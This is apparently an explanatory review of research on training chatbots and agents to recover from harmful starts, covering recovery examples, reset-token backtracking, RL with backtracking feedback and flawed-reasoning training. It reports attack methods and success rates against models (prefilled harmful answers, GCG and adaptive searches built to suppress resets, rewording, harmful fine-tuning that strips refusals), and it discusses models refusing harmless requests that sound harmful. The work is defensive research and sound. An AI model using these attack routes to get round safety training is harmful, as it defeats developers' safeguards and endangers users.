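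Raw failed runs are doubtful training material, and leaving them out may lower an agent's benchmark score by only a couple of tasks. But a developer who deletes them can't use them as starting points for recoveries, as Hu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues did.

Some developers now filter runs in ways that preserve examples of recovery. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) uses a language model to drop runs in which the agent ignores an error or repeats the same command, and keep runs in which it works out the cause and changes its approach. *AREX-2* (2026) requires a good final score but deliberately accepts runs that include failed attempts and abandoned approaches. It masks the loss on steps that make no progress, so the model learns to produce only the steps that led out of a setback.

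## Chatbots trained to return to a refusal

A chatbot, like a computer-use agent, can get into a bad state because each word it chooses depends on what it has already written. Ordinary safety training gives it little practice at recovering. The training examples pair harmful requests with answers that refuse from the first word, so none shows an answer that begins to comply and then stops.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, point out that people who write example answers have no natural reason to refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning rarely produces such examples either, because it scores answers that the model writes itself, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening. The Pong agent similarly lost its experience of danger as it became good at avoiding it.

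### How far safety training reaches

Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and compared how a safety-trained model and its untrained base version predicted every token of those answers. At position k, they measured

D(k) = Σ π_safe(w | x, h) log [π_safe(w | x, h) / π_base(w | x, h)],

where x is the request, h is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and the sum runs over every possible next token w. The result is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

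For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the safety-trained model's predictions differed greatly from the base model's over the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but were similar after that.

The base models also seemed much safer when their answers started with a standard refusal phrase. For Llama 2's base version, this cut harmful answers from 68.6% of the requests to between 2.1% and 16.4%. The model had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by changing how answers begin.

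The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training reduces the first probability to zero, the product is zero even if the second is still 1. The model would then score as perfectly safe on a test made up only of harmful questions.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) suggests why training mostly affects the first words of a refusal. As with inoculation, training changes a model less on text the model already finds likely. Once a refusal has begun, the base model finds the remaining words fairly predictable, so they contribute less to training. The paper's proof assumes that the model is almost certain of these later words, but the measured probabilities were around 0.5, so the proof explains the tendency better than its exact size.

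### Refusals that follow a harmful beginning

To fill the gap, Qi and colleagues built what they call safety recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. The loss is

−log π(r | x, first k tokens of h).

They set k to zero half of the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise picked it at random between 1 and 100. When k is above zero, the text breaks off in the middle of a harmful sentence and starts refusing, which neither a human writer nor a safety-trained model would be likely to do.

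Training includes the harmful beginning of a response but doesn't reward the model for reproducing it. Recovery training for computer-use agents works the same way.

The team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training, on 256 such examples. To keep the model useful, they also included ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers. Where there are two figures, they come from two sets of requests.

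| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has already begun harmfully | 42.1–57.0% | 2.8–4.5% |
| GCG, the automated prompt search | 36.5%, 65.6% | 18.4%, 19.0% |
| Varied settings for random word choice | 54.9%, 84.3% | 11.3%, 1.0% |

Usefulness fell slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the share of answers judged better went from 51.8% to 49.5%.

These results alone can't show that the harmful beginnings mattered, because the model also received extra training on refusals. Lyu and colleagues made the missing comparison by training the same model on the same safety data in three ways, three times each. They then counted harmful answers when the harm came at the start of an answer or at a random point in it.

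| Further training | Harm at the start | Harm at a random point |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Refusals after harmful beginnings | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Refusals after harm at varied points | 7–21% | 3–6% |

The models in the first two rows learned the same refusals, so the difference in their results must come from the harmful text placed before those refusals. But the model trained with that text learned to recover mainly at the points where it had practised. For the last row, the team chose the points where the model was most inclined to continue the harmful answer, and this greatly improved recovery later in the answer.

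### A token that discards the beginning

A chatbot trained on recovery examples still leaves the harmful opening on the user's screen. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), a team from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University gave the model a reset token. When the model produces it, the software discards the response so far and shows the user only what follows. The discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer.

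Safety datasets often contain both a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request. Ordinary fine-tuning discards the unsafe answer, but Zhang, Chi and colleagues used it too. They used a classifier to pick out an unsafe beginning, then trained the model to follow it with the reset token and the safe answer. They applied no loss to the unsafe beginning itself.

They then used DPO with two kinds of pairs. In the first, the preferred answer begins unsafely and resets, while the rejected answer begins the same way and continues. In the second, the preferred answer is safe and uninterrupted, while the rejected answer resets for no reason and turns unsafe. Since both answers in a pair share their opening, the opening's probability cancels out of the comparison, so DPO doesn't reward the model for writing the unsafe words either.

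They trained the base versions of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) with and without backtracking. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer.

| Test | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, backtracking | Llama, ordinary | Llama, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Answer has already begun harmfully | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
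| GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| Search adapted to the defence | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |
| Automated rewording | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |

The ordinary models also went through DPO, which trained them to avoid the unsafe answers. After this training, Llama was still almost unable to recover once a harmful answer had begun. The improvement came from training models to recover from those same answers.

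After fine-tuning on examples of resetting, Llama used the reset token in only 0.2% of its answers to harmful requests and was hardly safer than the ordinary model. After DPO, it used the token in 49.9% of those answers.

That is about ten times the rate at which the ordinary model answered unsafely, but many of the resets seem to have discarded harmless text. When the team strongly suppressed the reset token, unsafe answers only doubled, to about 3%, still below the ordinary model's 5.2%. This is evidence against the possibility that the model had learned to begin badly because it could always start again.

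After a needless reset, the user may still get an answer, but later. On the harmful requests, resetting delayed the first visible word by about a second on average, and a mild penalty on the reset token removed most of the delay with little loss of safety. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. In a test of general helpfulness, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 out of 10, while Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

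The adapted search aimed both to produce a harmful answer and to keep the model from resetting. It succeeded less often than automated rewording, which took no account of the reset token, so an attacker could clearly do better than 21% against Llama. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate. With ten attempts per request, the model gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of requests, compared with 66% for the ordinary Llama. Zhang, Chi and colleagues consider the protection far from adequate.

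### Practice on the model's own mistakes

Discarding a whole answer is wasteful if the only problem is one offensive comment in several pages of good code. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained models to name the type of violation and give the number of tokens to delete. The software removes that many tokens, and the model continues the answer from there.

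For fine-tuning, the team made 300,000 examples by inserting harmful passages into safe answers that the model had written. Because they had the original answers, they knew exactly where each passage began and how the answer should continue.

The model then practised on its own answers with GRPO, the method used to train the terminal agents. Another language model, the critic, looked for violations and assigned a reward:

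| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Wrote something unsafe and corrected it well | +1 |
| Backtracked over a real violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Backtracked over harmless text | −0.5 |
| Left a violation in the answer | −1 |

The team tested five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models on harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It also tested them on answers where it had inserted harmful content partway through. The ranges cover all five models.

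| Training | Harmful requests | Harm inserted partway |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| Fine-tuning on inserted harm | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| The same plus reinforcement learning with backtracking | 1–2% | 3–7% |

Fine-tuning on inserted harmful content was enough when the test also inserted it. When the models produced the harmful content themselves, they did much better after training on their own mistakes. Ross and colleagues' DAgger is based on the same reasoning.

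The models seem to have learned to correct harmful answers more than to avoid starting them. When the team stopped one model from backtracking, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 22% for a model trained with reinforcement learning but without backtracking. This may be because a corrected answer gets the same reward as one that was safe from the start.

The gains don't require a highly accurate critic. With one that was right on only 82% of test cases, the rate on harmful requests was still 2% to 4%. Scores on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed. But those tests don't include harmless requests that sound harmful, so they don't measure whether the models refuse too much.

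Sel and colleagues also report that GCG succeeded on fewer than 5% of requests, even when the search was designed to suppress backtracking. The size of that improvement is uncertain because their four baseline figures for GCG and varied sampling settings match, to the decimal, those Qi and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat, although Sel and colleagues used newer models in their experiments.

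### Recovering from too much caution

A model that learns to break off harmful answers may also start breaking off harmless ones. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, trained models that write out their reasoning before answering to avoid both harmful answers and needless refusals. In about half of the safety examples, the model had to continue from another model's flawed reasoning. This reasoning leaned towards helping with harmful requests and towards refusing harmless requests that sounded harmful. Reinforcement learning rewarded a good final answer and trained the model only on the words after the flawed part.

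An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way gave safe answers to 98.7% of harmful requests after a flawed start, compared with 79.2% for a model trained on the same requests and rewards but without flawed starts. On requests that disguised their purpose, tested without a flawed start, the shares were 88.8% and 72.9%. The model trained on flawed starts also scored higher for helpfulness on harmless requests that sound harmful, at 91.9% compared with 78.0%. It still gave safe answers to 97.4% of harmful requests after three rounds of attempts to return it to the flawed reasoning.

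Training with safe beginnings instead of flawed ones made the model less safe than training with no supplied beginnings, probably because it could earn its reward by continuing the reasoning it was given. Supplying flawed beginnings for every harmful request worked less well than supplying them for only some, since the model no longer practised starting safely by itself. In these tests, which supplied no beginnings for harmless requests, a larger share of flawed beginnings also led to more needless refusals.

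### How well the protection lasts

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports the most critical outside test of recovery examples, using Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models trained with Qi and colleagues' method. After a harmful beginning of 500 tokens, five times the longest in that training, the Gemma model refused 47% to 61% of the time. The original model almost never refused, so this was a large improvement, but it was still far from reliable.

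Recovery training lowered the average success rate of four automated attacks that change the request. The rate fell from 47% to 12% on Llama, but only from 76.5% to 62.5% on Gemma. After the training, Gemma refused slightly fewer harmless requests that sounded harmful (12.8%, down from 14.0%), while Llama refused more.

Later training can also remove the protection. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions cut Gemma's refusal rate from 90% to 10% when its response began with 100 tokens of harmful text. Qi and colleagues had found that their Llama model withstood harmless fine-tuning better than the original, so the result may depend on the model. They agree that training on harmful examples still removes the protection.

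Harmful fine-tuning can leave a model that begins to refuse and then complies. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian et al., 2026) looked at 68 requests for which a harmfully fine-tuned coding model initially gave refusal a probability of 0.6 to 0.9. The model went on to write harmful text for 52 of them.

### Current models and other remedies

Some newer models still have this weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* found it in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which refused less than a quarter of the time once a harmful answer was well under way. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found it in all 50 open-weight models tested, from six providers. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described safety training as concentrated in the first few tokens, and proposed having the model assess a request before answering.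 None of these tests covered the strongest closed models of late 2026, so it is unclear how far their developers have fixed the problem.

Methods other than recovery examples can also make safety training reach further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that preference training arranged in stages suppressed harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds reflections on safety earlier, during pretraining, much as other teams have rewritten harmful web text.

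A model's activations may also indicate that its answer is harmful even when the model continues it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fitted linear probes to the activations of several models partway through their answers, and the probes separated harmful from harmless text with more than 99.5% accuracy. When software stopped the answers that the probe flagged, Gemma's refusal rate after a long harmful beginning rose to nearly 100%, and the software wrongly stopped only 0.4% of answers to harmless requests that sounded harmful. The model needed no training on recovery, although the probe was trained on 10,000 harmful conversations.
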